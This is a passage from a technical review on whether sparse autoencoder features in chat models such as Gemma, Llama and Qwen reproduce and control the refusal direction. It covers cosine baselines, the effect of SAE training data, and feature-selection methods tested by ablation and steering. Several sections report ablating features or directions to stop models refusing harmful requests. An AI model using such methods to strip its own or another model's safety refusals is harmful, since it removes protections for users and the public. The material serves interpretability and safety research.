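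The reconstruction cosine is 1 in this example, but it can be 1 even when the reconstruction is poor. If all three features were half as active, $r_{\text{SAE}}$ would be (0.5, 0, 0) and its cosine with $r$ would still be 1. The relative squared error, $\lVert r - r_{\text{SAE}}\rVert^2/\lVert r\rVert^2$, takes length into account and would be 0.25. The cosine can also be 1 when the SAE makes a large error on every request, provided the error is always the same, because a constant offset cancels in a difference of means (*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, 2026).

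Conversely, an SAE can reconstruct activations well in general and still have a poor reconstruction cosine. If activations have length 100 and $r$ has length 10, then $r$ amounts to only 1% of an activation's squared length, so an SAE could omit it entirely and still reconstruct the other 99%.

The regression shows how many features are needed to approximate the refusal direction $r$, which the reconstruction cosine does not. Researchers choose $k$ features, usually those with the largest activation differences, positive or negative, and find the coefficients $c_i$ that bring $\sum_i c_i d_i$ as close as possible to $r$. Repeating this for different values of $k$ shows whether a few features are enough or the direction is spread over hundreds.

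For a single feature, the regression error is $1 - \cos^2(d_i, r)$. Feature 1 alone leaves an error of 0.36, and features 1 and 2 together leave none. Feature 3 is irrelevant, but it alone would leave an error of only 0.08. The choice of features matters so much because, once they have been chosen, the regression uses their decoder directions and ignores their activations.

The regression coefficients can also differ from the activation differences, even in sign. A low error therefore means that some combination of the $k$ features points along $r$, but it may not be the combination that is active on harmful requests.

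Some of the fit is due to chance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $k$ random directions capture on average $k/d$ of the squared length of any given vector. With 1,024 dimensions, 32 random directions capture about 3%, and 1,024 of them reproduce any vector perfectly. A regression on SAE features should therefore be compared with one on random directions. Miao and colleagues used a similar control in their steering tests, comparing the space spanned by their 32 features with random subspaces.

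### What counts as a high cosine

The squared cosine between a feature and the refusal direction is the share of the direction's squared length that the feature accounts for. A feature with a cosine of 0.5 therefore accounts for only a quarter, and a feature needs a cosine of about 0.71 to account for half.

Even a good feature may not have a cosine close to 1 with the difference in means. In the imaginary model described earlier, requests about weapons and requests about fraud set off separate triggers along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the difference in means points along the diagonal between them. A feature that matches the weapons trigger exactly has a cosine of 0.71 with that diagonal.

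*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that can detect this kind of problem: the cosine between each prompt pair's difference in activations and the average difference. In the imaginary model, this cosine would also be 0.71 for every pair, indicating that the average direction fits none of the requests exactly. For unpaired requests, one could subtract the average harmless activation from each harmful request's activation and measure the cosine in the same way.

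A small cosine could arise by chance. The cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction in $d$ dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.031 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. This is because the cosine behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector, and the squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$.

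*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* treats a cosine as above chance if it exceeds two standard deviations. This threshold is reasonable for comparing two directions chosen in advance, but in a dictionary of 65,536 random features, about 3,000 would pass it, counting both positive and negative cosines.

Researchers who search a whole dictionary for the best match need to know the largest cosine expected by chance. Among 32,768 random features in 1,024 dimensions, it is about 0.13. Among 65,536 random features in 4,096 dimensions, roughly the size of the Qwen3-8B SAEs, it is about 0.07, and searching all 36 layers at once raises it only to about 0.08.

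These figures assume that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but in real models they aren't. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that a layer's additions to the residual stream of a Llama model cluster in about 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between the additions of neighbouring layers at unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the value for evenly spread directions. If SAE features were equally crowded, the largest cosine expected by chance would be around 0.14 instead of 0.07.

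The effect can be much larger than that. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, took a difference in means from 128 pairs of examples about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 320 random directions of each of three kinds:

| How the random directions were made | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
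| Anywhere in the space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the eight directions along which activations vary most | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| From the same pairs, with labels swapped at random | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The second row is close to $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354, the value we would expect if the sycophancy direction lay entirely within those eight dimensions. A feature that writes within them could therefore have a cosine of 0.3 with the sycophancy direction even if it is unrelated to sycophancy.

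For the third row, the researchers swapped the two members of some pairs at random and recomputed the average difference. Swapping removes the consistent link between the label and the activations but keeps everything else about the data. Researchers can test refusal the same way by repeatedly shuffling which requests count as harmful, recomputing the direction, and finding the feature with the highest cosine similarity to it. If the best match with the real direction is no better than the best matches with the shuffled ones, it is not evidence that the SAE has a refusal feature.

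This baseline can also be too strict. Suppose all 128 pairs differ by exactly (4, 0) and a random shuffle swaps 58 of them. The 70 unswapped pairs outnumber the swapped ones by 12, so the average difference is 12/128 of (4, 0), or (0.375, 0). This vector is less than a tenth as long as the real one but points the same way, so a feature that matches the real direction perfectly also matches the shuffled one perfectly. More pairs would make the shuffled vector shorter without changing its cosine, which is why the spread in the third row does not shrink as the dataset grows.

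Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how closely the shuffled directions align with the real one. Another option is to compare dot products, which depend on the vectors' lengths. In the example, a feature along (1, 0) has a dot product of 4 with the real difference and 0.375 with the shuffled one.

A feature's cosine with the refusal direction is a poor guide to whether the feature controls behaviour, even when the cosine is well above chance. The one feature in the top eight of all three of Kazei's lists had a cosine of 0.16 with one version of the refusal direction and 0.25 with another. Both are far above the chance level of about 0.02, but a cosine of 0.16 means the feature accounts for less than 3% of the direction's squared length. Adding the feature still made the model start its replies with refusal phrases, as adding the direction did. By contrast, *On the Generalization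 of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between steering vectors that had no effect on the behaviour of Qwen3.5 9B.

### Which refusal direction

All of these measures except the activation difference depend on how researchers compute the refusal direction. A common alternative to the difference in means is to use the weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. Kazei found an angle of 63 degrees (a cosine of 0.45) between the directions these two methods give. The difference in means reflected the questions' topics and how recent their subjects were, while the probe put more weight on whatever distinguished individual refusals from wrong answers. A third direction, optimised to make the model open with a refusal phrase, had a cosine of 0.64 with the feature whose cosines with versions of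 the probe direction were 0.16 and 0.25.

Researchers often standardise activations before they train a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The probe's weights then apply to the standardised coordinates, and Miao and colleagues show that researchers have to divide the weights by the same standard deviations before comparing them with decoder directions. If the weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the direction in the original space is (1, 0.1), which is 39 degrees away from (1, 1).

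Noise in the estimated refusal direction lowers its cosine with every feature. If the direction computed from a few hundred requests has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that unlimited requests would give, a feature that exactly matches the unlimited-request direction will score only 0.8. A simple way to check for noise, similar to the bootstrapping described earlier, is to split the requests randomly in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, most directions scored at least 0.91 on this check, but a few scored as low as 0.45.

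### Layer, token position and sign

The derivation of $r_{\text{SAE}}$ holds only if the features and the refusal direction come from the same layer and token. Cosines can be computed across layers and tokens, and researchers often compare features from many layers with a refusal direction from one. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* defends such comparisons, arguing that directions from different layers share one space because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

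A model can represent the same thing differently at different depths, even though its layers share a space. In one of that paper's comparisons, a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the others, while the rest had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. Features may therefore score higher just because their layer is near the one the refusal direction came from. Yeo and colleagues suspect this bias is why picking features by cosine alone failed in Gemma 2 2B. Comparing each layer's features with a direction from the same layer avoids the bias, but some of those directions may have little effect on refusal.

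The refusal direction also needs to come from the same point within a layer as the activations the SAE was trained on. For the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei trained one probe on activations before the model's final rescaling step and another on activations after it. The probes were almost equally accurate (88.9% and 89.4%), but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.49.

Token position affects both the refusal direction and the feature activations. Miao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's turn with the last token before the reply, and probes separated refused from answered requests almost equally well at both. In Llama 3.1 8B they scored 0.988 and 0.998 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But equally accurate probes can point in quite different directions, so the choice of token may still change which features look aligned with the refusal direction. *COSMIC*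 (2025) says an earlier method is less general across models because it considers only the last template token.

The activation difference can miss a feature entirely if it is measured at the wrong position. For example, a feature that responds to the word "bomb" may be strongly active on that word and inactive by the end of the template. To catch such features, Yeo and colleagues took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the request, which worked much better in their tests than its average over the request. However, the differences between these maximum values, multiplied by the decoder directions, no longer add up to $r_{\text{SAE}}$.

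The sign of a cosine shows whether a vector points towards refusal or away from it, and taking the absolute value removes that information. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that a persona vector had cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 with the refusal directions of a Llama and a Qwen model, while random vectors stayed within 0.05 of zero. The paper concludes that the persona vector partly opposes refusal.

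Yeo and colleagues rank features by signed cosine, which finds those that write towards refusal and leaves out those that write away from it. The omission can matter, because a feature may contribute to the refusal direction by being inactive on harmful requests. In the worked example, the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0). Suppose a feature writes along (−1, 0, 0) and has an average activation of 1 on harmless requests and 0 on harmful ones. Its activation difference is −1, and −1 times (−1, 0, 0) is (1, 0, 0), the whole refusal direction. But its cosine with that direction is −1, so a signed ranking puts it at the bottom. Miao and colleagues rank by absolute cosine, which puts it at the top.

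## How well sparse autoencoders reproduce the refusal direction

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) was an early attempt to split the refusal direction into SAE features. A researcher who goes by neverix and several colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of Phi-3 Mini, a chat model from Microsoft with 3.8 billion parameters, and looked for a few features whose decoder directions add up to the refusal direction. Two to four features were enough, while a single feature did worse.

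They chose the features by gradient pursuit. Each step adds the feature whose decoder direction best matches the part of the target not yet reproduced, then readjusts the coefficients of all the features chosen so far. Like the decoder cosine, this method could pick features that harmful requests never activate. However, when they also ranked features by activation difference, the top two were the same two that gradient pursuit had picked. Judging by the passages that activate them most, both features relate to refusal, and one responds more to apologies.

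Ablating the rebuilt direction worked better than ablating the original, and four features gave the best overall results. However, neverix and colleagues recovered the original direction from the weights of a modified Phi-3 that someone else had released, instead of computing a difference in means. They call this method "a bit questionable", and a poor original would be easy to beat. They also doubt that the results are robust, because the results got worse with either more or fewer features and come from only 100 requests.

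Gradient pursuit did less well on a direction for sycophancy. In Phi-3, three features gave a weaker version of the direction, and in Gemma and Gemma 2 the team found no small combination that worked. This slightly supports the refusal result, because it shows that the method doesn't find a few working features for every direction.

### Web text against chat

Phi-3 Mini has no public base version, so neverix and colleagues trained their SAEs on instructions and replies instead of ordinary web text, a choice that may have mattered a great deal. By contrast, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) started from Krzyzanowski's finding that the refusal direction was spread over many features in a public Gemma 2 2B SAE trained on the kind of text used for base models.

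To test whether the training data was responsible, they trained two SAEs that differed only in their data. Both had 32,768 features and used activations from the middle of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model whose activations consist of 1,024 numbers. Each SAE trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chatbots. They put both datasets into Qwen's chat template, treating each Pile passage as a user's request, so both SAEs saw the template tokens during training.

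| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81% |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75% |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 81% |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on, but only by six or seven percentage points. On these general measures, the web-text SAE looks slightly worse for studying a chat model.

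The gap between the chat-trained SAE and the web-text SAE was much larger on refusal. Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The chat-trained SAE reconstructed this direction with significantly higher cosine similarity and much lower relative squared error. In the regression, it took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to do better than one feature from the chat-trained SAE.

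They also examined the three features with the largest activation differences in each SAE:

| SAE trained on | Activation difference | When the feature is active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 1.55 | template tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | the same, often when the request is sexual |
| Chat | −0.79 | template tokens after a harmless request |
| Web text | 1.18 | template tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
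| Web text | 0.99 | line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | template tokens after a harmless request |

The activation differences are similar in size in both SAEs, so the web-text SAE also has features that respond differently to the two kinds of request. But two of its top three features have no obvious connection with refusal. These descriptions come from a quick look at the passages that activate each feature most, and the researchers warn that they may be wrong.

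In the chat-trained SAE, the feature at the top of this list also has the highest cosine with the refusal direction. In the web-text SAE, the feature with the highest cosine is not in the table. It is active on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers think it represents references to harm in general. Ablating the chat-trained SAE's feature reduced refusals more than ablating the web-text SAE's feature, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction itself. The researchers counted only refusal phrases in this test, but they read some of the replies to check that the model was not producing nonsense.

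### Why a web-text SAE might lack a refusal feature

Kissane and colleagues suggest that the web-text SAE lacks a good refusal feature because harmful requests are rare in web text, even though harmful text in general is common. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training favours the ones that most reduce its average error.

Suppose a feature for harmful requests would reduce the squared error by 25 whenever it is active, but in web text it would be active on only one token in ten million. It would then reduce the error by an average of 0.0000025 per token. A feature for a minor point of punctuation might reduce the error by only 1, but on one token in a thousand, for an average of 0.001 per token. The punctuation feature would therefore reduce the SAE's average error 400 times as much. If the training data is chat and harmful requests end on one token in 10,000, the feature for them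 would reduce the error by an average of 0.0025 per token, which is more than the punctuation feature does.

If this explanation is right, the training text should affect how well an SAE reconstructs the refusal direction more than the model version does. To test this, the team trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one with web text and one with chat data. They compared all four SAEs against the same refusal direction, taken from the chat model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and its best single feature was also more closely aligned with the direction.

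An SAE trained only on users' messages also reproduced the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE, although it had only 100 million training tokens. Its training data included harmful requests but no refusals. The result makes sense because researchers compute the refusal direction from activations before the reply begins.

The success of the base-model SAE may not extend to other models. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Qwen 1.5 0.5B was one of the two base models whose refusals depended on the refusal direction. An SAE trained on a base model that lacks the direction could not learn it, however much chat data was used.

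There is broader evidence that the choice of text matters more than the choice between base and chat model, at least for general reconstruction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on web text for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Testing the SAEs on chat instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and also switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the models' original training data.

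The researchers acknowledge that their experiments on Qwen 1.5 0.5B are limited to one very small chat model and one type of SAE, the standard ReLU design, which most newer releases have replaced with TopK or JumpReLU. The experiments also include only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset.

Having only one SAE per combination matters because SAEs can learn different features when only their random starting weights differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026) reports that two such SAEs, each with about 131,000 features and trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs, but a refusal feature could still appear in one training run of a web-text SAE and not in another.

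All three SAEs trained on chat data beat the web-text SAE for the chat model. This ranking alone is weak evidence, because the web-text SAE would come last of the four one time in four by chance. The size of the gap, one feature against more than 32, is harder to attribute to chance.

### Newer SAEs

Galichin and colleagues ran a similar regression in Gemma 2 2B with a newer type of SAE. It was a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the base model's activations over two billion tokens of web text, five times as many as in the earlier study. They calculated activation differences twice, once in the chat model and once in the base model, and used the top features from each list to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction:

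| Number of features | Cosine, features chosen in the chat model | Cosine, features chosen in the base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The best result here is a cosine of 0.51, which means that 64 features account for only 26% of the direction's squared length. That is well above chance, since 64 random directions would capture at most about 3% in a model with 2,304-dimensional activations. But it agrees with the earlier finding that no small set of features in a web-text SAE reproduces the refusal direction.

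The regression probably understates how well this SAE can reproduce the refusal direction, because Galichin and colleagues used only features that were more active on harmful requests and allowed only positive coefficients. These restrictions exclude features that are active after harmless requests, such as the third-ranked feature in each of Kissane and colleagues' SAEs.

The rebuilt directions controlled refusal better than their cosine similarities to the true refusal direction would suggest. Ablating the one built from 64 features chosen in the chat model lowered the safety score on harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, which matched the effect of ablating the true direction. Adding it on harmless requests caused refusals only about half the time. This may be partly because the rebuilt direction is too short, since a least-squares fit with a cosine of 0.51 is only about half as long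 as its target. The direction built from features chosen in the base model did much worse. Ablating it lowered the safety score only to about 0.7, and adding it almost never caused a refusal.

Only five features appeared in both sets of 64. The team concludes that refusal reuses features the base model already had for other purposes, and that chat training changes when these features become active without needing to create new ones. If so, we would not expect a web-text SAE to have a feature labelled "refusal", even though some combination of its features controls refusal.

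The Gemma 2 2B SAE has 65,536 features, twice as many as the 32,768 in the Qwen 1.5 0.5B SAEs, but Gemma's activations are also longer. Relative to activation length, the widths are similar, with about 28 features for each number in the activation for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a much wider SAE would learn a refusal feature from web text. Kissane and colleagues proposed testing this on the public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which come in several widths of up to a million features. These SAEs make it possible to change the width while keeping the model and the type of data the same.

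To find refusal features, He and colleagues used SAEs trained on chat versions of Qwen3. They recorded which features were active most often and most strongly while the assistant was refusing, and selected one each for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The refusal direction comes from tokens before the reply, so a feature chosen this way may represent the wording of a refusal and may not be close to the direction.

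### Tone, phrasing and the first word

Kazei also found that a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B consisted largely of features for tone and phrasing. In that study, the model refused only harmless factual questions about events after its training data ended, such as which album Taylor Swift released in April 2024. Its refusals nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei did not test whether this direction is the same as the one for harmful requests.

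The direction separated questions that the model refused from questions that it answered wrongly. The feature that best distinguished the two groups was for hedging, and it was active on 82% of the refusals and 12% of the wrong answers. A feature for official language such as "hereby" and "respectfully" was active on 97% of the refusals and 40% of the wrong answers. Other features were for apologies, polite requests and the first person. A feature for the word "As" at the start of a reply was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers.

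The "As" feature described earlier made the model start its replies with refusal phrases on all 30 test questions, each of which the model had previously answered wrongly. But only about 30% of the complete replies were refusals. In the rest, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. When Kazei forced the first word to be "As" without changing any activations, 37% of the replies were refusals. The feature therefore seems to work entirely by changing the first word, although 30 questions are too few to show that the two rates are equal.

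Kazei concludes that only one feature in the group produces the opening word that causes the effect, and that the others are correlated with refusal but don't cause it. The test of the apology feature makes this less certain. Adding it never made the model begin with "Sorry", but at the stronger of two settings, 13 of 30 replies began with "There", the model's second most common way to open a refusal. Eight replies in this test were refusals. The apology feature did have an effect, though a weaker one than the "As" feature. Kazei did not test the hedging feature on its own.

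It is unclear how much of this applies to refusals of harmful requests. Kazei worked at the end of the last layer, just before the model chooses the next token, so it is unsurprising that the features there relate to particular words. The studies by Kissane and Galichin and their colleagues used middle layers, where the model still has much of its processing to do. Kazei's SAE also came from the base model and explained only half of the variance in the chat model's activations at the end of the last layer, so some of its features may not represent what they appear to.

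### Several concepts or a missing feature

A refusal direction may take dozens of features to rebuild for two main reasons. It may be a mixture of several concepts, each with its own feature. Or the model may represent refusal as a single concept for which the SAE has no feature, so the regression approximates it with features that point in roughly the same direction. The cosine similarities between a single SAE's features and the refusal direction look much the same in both cases.

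Changing the SAE while keeping the direction fixed can help show whether the scatter comes from the direction or the SAE. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, reconstructing the direction took far fewer features with an SAE trained on chat data than with one trained on web text, so most of the scatter came from the web-text SAE. The reconstruction cosine supports this conclusion, because it was clearly lower for the web-text SAE even when all its features were used. Part of the direction was therefore missing from that SAE's features, not just spread over many of them.

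Finding a single feature for refusal would not prove that refusal is a single concept. Suppose the model recognises harm along (1, 0) and decides to refuse along (0, 1), and both have strength 1 on every harmful request in the SAE's training data, so the activation on these requests is always (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct it with two features, one per concept, or with one feature along (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41. Training penalises the number of active features, so it favours the single feature. To separate the two concepts, the SAE would need examples in which the model recognises harm but does not refuse, or refuses something harmless.

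Another test is to keep the same SAE but compute the direction from only one kind of request. If the original direction is a mixture because it averages over many kinds of request, the new one should need fewer features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives some reason to expect this, since it found that different categories of refusal have different directions. If the SAE lacks a refusal feature, narrowing the requests should make little difference.

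A third possibility is feature splitting, where the SAE learns several narrow refusal features instead of one broad one. The chat-trained SAE may already show some splitting, since one of its top features activates preferentially on sexual requests. Kissane suspects that training an SAE only on refusals would make splitting worse, because an SAE with few concepts to learn could use its spare features for rare combinations of those concepts. More chat data or a wider SAE could therefore spread the refusal direction across several features again.

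If an SAE has split refusal by topic, a request about weapons should activate the weapons feature and few of the others, whereas if refusal is a mixture of features, the same request should activate several of them at once. Kazei's figures fit a mixture. The hedging feature was active on 82% of refusals, the official-language and apology features on 97% each, and the "As" feature on all of them, so all four must have been active together on at least 76%. But those refusals were nearly identical in wording, and refusals of harmful requests may be more varied.

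When Kazei pushed activations along the full direction, several of the tone features became more active. Pushing along the "As" feature alone eventually switched the hedging feature off, yet the replies changed in much the same way. In that model, the direction therefore includes features that aren't necessary to start a refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a vector that accounts for only a quarter of the direction's squared length was just as effective as ablating the full direction, which also suggests that parts of the direction are unnecessary. The other three quarters may include topic, style and noise, but the experiment can't show which, or whether some of it would also affect refusal on its own.

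The evidence suggests that SAEs also lack the right feature for detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they report that an ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fitted them and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. If the model's own representation of harmful intent were made up of those features, they should have worked about as well as the probe there. More likely, many of them just happened to match the requests used in training.

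## Whether features close to the direction control refusal

A feature close to the refusal direction can contribute little to refusals, as in the earlier worked example. A feature far from the direction can also contribute more than one close to it. Suppose that harmful requests lie on average 10 units further along the refusal direction than harmless ones, and that every decoder direction has length 1. Feature A has a cosine of 0.9 with the refusal direction but an activation of only 0.5 on harmful requests. Feature B has a cosine of 0.2 and an activation of 20. Ablating A removes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 units, less than a twentieth of the gap, while ablating B removes 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, or two-fifths of it.

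Steering reverses the order, because raising A's activation by 12 adds 10.8 units, more than the whole gap, while raising B's by 12 adds only 2.4. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse, so adding a vector that points almost the same way should too, even if the model never uses the corresponding feature. A successful steering test is therefore weak evidence that a feature close to that direction contributes to ordinary refusals, which ablation tests more directly.

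These sums also leave out a feature's effects by other routes. Feng and colleagues found that about half of an effect on refusal from neurons in QwQ-32B can remain after accounting for direct overlap with the direction.

The "As" feature that Kazei found in Qwen3-1.7B is a more extreme case. Its cosine with the probe direction used for steering was 0.25. Yet steering with the feature made every test reply open like a refusal, using a push about half as long as was needed with the probe direction. That push moved the activations only about an eighth as far along the probe direction, so nearly all of the effect must have come from the part of the feature perpendicular to it. The probe that Kazei trained on activations before the model's final rescaling step separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other direction, but had the weakest effect when used for steering.

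### Four ways to choose features

Yeo and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity identifies features that control refusal. They compared four methods of choosing a small set of features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Features chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Cosine | closest to the refusal direction, from all layers together |
| Activation difference | largest difference in peak activation between harmful and harmless requests |
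| Attribution | largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply |
| Cosine, then attribution | largest estimated effect among the features closest to the direction in each layer |

The exact way to measure a feature's effect is to change that feature alone, run the model, and see what happens to the reply. This is impractical when the SAEs for all of a model's layers have over a million features between them. Attribution instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let $m$ be the probability that the reply begins like an answer ("Here") minus the probability that it begins like a refusal ("I"). If feature $i$ changes from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the estimated effect is

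$$\Delta m_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

The gradient is the rate at which $m$ changes with the feature, and the second factor is the size of the change in the feature.

The estimate can be badly wrong when refusal does not vary linearly with the feature. Suppose a model refuses whenever a feature is above 2, and the feature is at 10. A small change to the feature makes no difference, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero, even though removing the feature would end the refusal. Yeo and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the feature's current value and its value after removal.

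They then tested the chosen features with the same two kinds of test used for the refusal direction. They suppressed the features on 300 harmful requests from three public collections, and a classifier judged whether the replies contained the harmful material requested. They used this classifier because phrase matching and Llama Guard had both misjudged nonsensical or irrelevant replies. They also raised the features on 100 harmless requests and counted refusals.

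Selecting features by cosine similarity and then by attribution worked best overall, and the selected features also made both models refuse harmless requests. Cosine similarity alone worked in Llama but failed in Gemma, whether the researchers suppressed or raised the features. Attribution alone did much worse than the combination.

Yeo and colleagues think attribution alone did badly because it considers only the first word of the reply. Kazei's experiment showed that a reply can open like a refusal without being one. In Gemma, the features that attribution ranked highest often concerned "creativity" or "programming syntax". Such features could make "Here" a more likely first word without being involved in the decision to refuse.

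They attribute the failure in Gemma of selecting features by cosine similarity alone to the bias described earlier, which favours features from layers near the refusal direction's layer. Cosine similarity alone may therefore miss features in earlier layers that lead to refusal indirectly. The combined method takes candidates from every layer, so it can still select those features.

A less likely explanation is that the SAEs fail to capture the refusal direction. The Gemma SAEs captured most of it, since the direction computed from their reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true one. This rose to 0.98 after further training on chat data.

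The layer explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it separately. Unlike cosine alone, the combined method takes candidates layer by layer and then ranks them by attribution. Testing the layer-by-layer cosine ranking without attribution would have shown which change mattered. Even with candidates from every layer, most of the features the combined method chose in Gemma came from layers close to the one that supplied the direction.

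The Llama SAEs are also a different type (TopK) from the Gemma SAEs (JumpReLU), and Yeo and colleagues suspect that this is why the simpler methods did better in Llama. Each model was tested with only one type of SAE, so we can't tell whether the model or the SAE made the difference.

They also checked how much each intervention harmed the models' other abilities, and included ablation of the refusal direction itself for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

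| Intervention | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, ARC | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.2 | 73.7 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Refusal direction | 59.8 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Cosine | 57.6 | 72.1 | 84.3 | 77.8 |
| Activation difference | 23.2 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| Attribution | 60.0 | 73.8 | 85.5 | 79.2 |
| Cosine, then attribution | 60.1 | 72.9 | 84.2 | 77.6 |

In Gemma, suppressing the features chosen by the combined method did slightly less damage than ablating the direction. In Llama, it did more damage on ARC and about the same on GSM8K. Neither intervention was consistently less damaging, and many of the differences are small enough to be noise. The researchers also ablated the direction in every layer but changed features only in the layers where they had chosen some, so the two interventions weren't equally extensive.

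The only clear result is that selecting features by activation difference worked badly in Gemma, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.2% to 23.2%. Yeo and colleagues say this method often picks irrelevant features. Features can be more active on harmful requests for many reasons, and the model may need some of them for ordinary tasks.

A further limitation is that they chose a separate set of features for each request and tested it on that same request. The results therefore show that a small set of features can control the refusal of a given request, but not that one fixed set works for all of them. (They tested shared sets in a separate experiment on different kinds of harmful request.)

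### What preselection leaves out

Of the four methods, only the activation difference is independent of the refusal direction. Attribution also depends on it, because $f_i'$ in the paper's version is the feature's activation after removing the direction. If the direction is a poor guide to what makes the model refuse, the other three methods share that problem.

Yeo and colleagues warn that preselecting features by their cosine similarity to the refusal direction can work no better than the direction itself, and that it may not extend to requests the model is especially resistant to answering. Their small feature sets may also have missed features that matter.

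For example, suppose the imaginary model with separate triggers for weapons and fraud also has a third trigger, for privacy violations, that points along its own axis. If the requests used to compute the direction include no privacy violations, the direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the third trigger is (0, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0, so preselection discards the third trigger before attribution can measure its effect. A researcher who then tested the remaining features on weapons and fraud would find that they worked well and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

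Features that control refusal can have low cosines with the refusal direction. The features that Yeo and colleagues found to be most directly involved in refusal had an average cosine of 0.23, compared with 0.19 for features more specific to one kind of harm. A cosine of 0.23 is well above chance, but a feature with that cosine accounts for only about 5% of the direction's squared length. Cosine can therefore help narrow a million features to a shortlist, but it is much less useful for ranking the features on it.

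### Features that become active when others are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) identified sets of features in the same two models that stopped many refusals when ablated together. About two-thirds of these features were inactive on harmful requests in an ordinary run. This is a problem for testing only features that are active on harmful requests, which seems reasonable because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

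Ablating the inactive features helped stop the models from refusing. When the researchers ablated only the other features, the models refused many of the requests again. The inactive features must therefore have become active once the others were ablated. This kind of compensation is known as the hydra effect.

Suppose a model refuses whenever features A and B together write at least 4 units along the refusal direction. On harmful requests, A writes 5 units. B could also write 5, but an intermediate layer keeps it at 0 whenever A is active. Ablating A lets B rise to 5, so the model still refuses. Ablating B alone changes nothing because B is already at 0. Testing the features one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though ablating both stops the refusals. The results would be the same if both features were normally active and either was enough by itself to cause refusal.

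Before A is ablated, B has a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction, is inactive on harmful requests, and has no effect when ablated. A feature that points along the refusal direction but has no part in refusal would look the same. Attribution can also miss B because it estimates each feature's effect separately. To tell a backup from an irrelevant feature, researchers have to ablate features in combination, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features.

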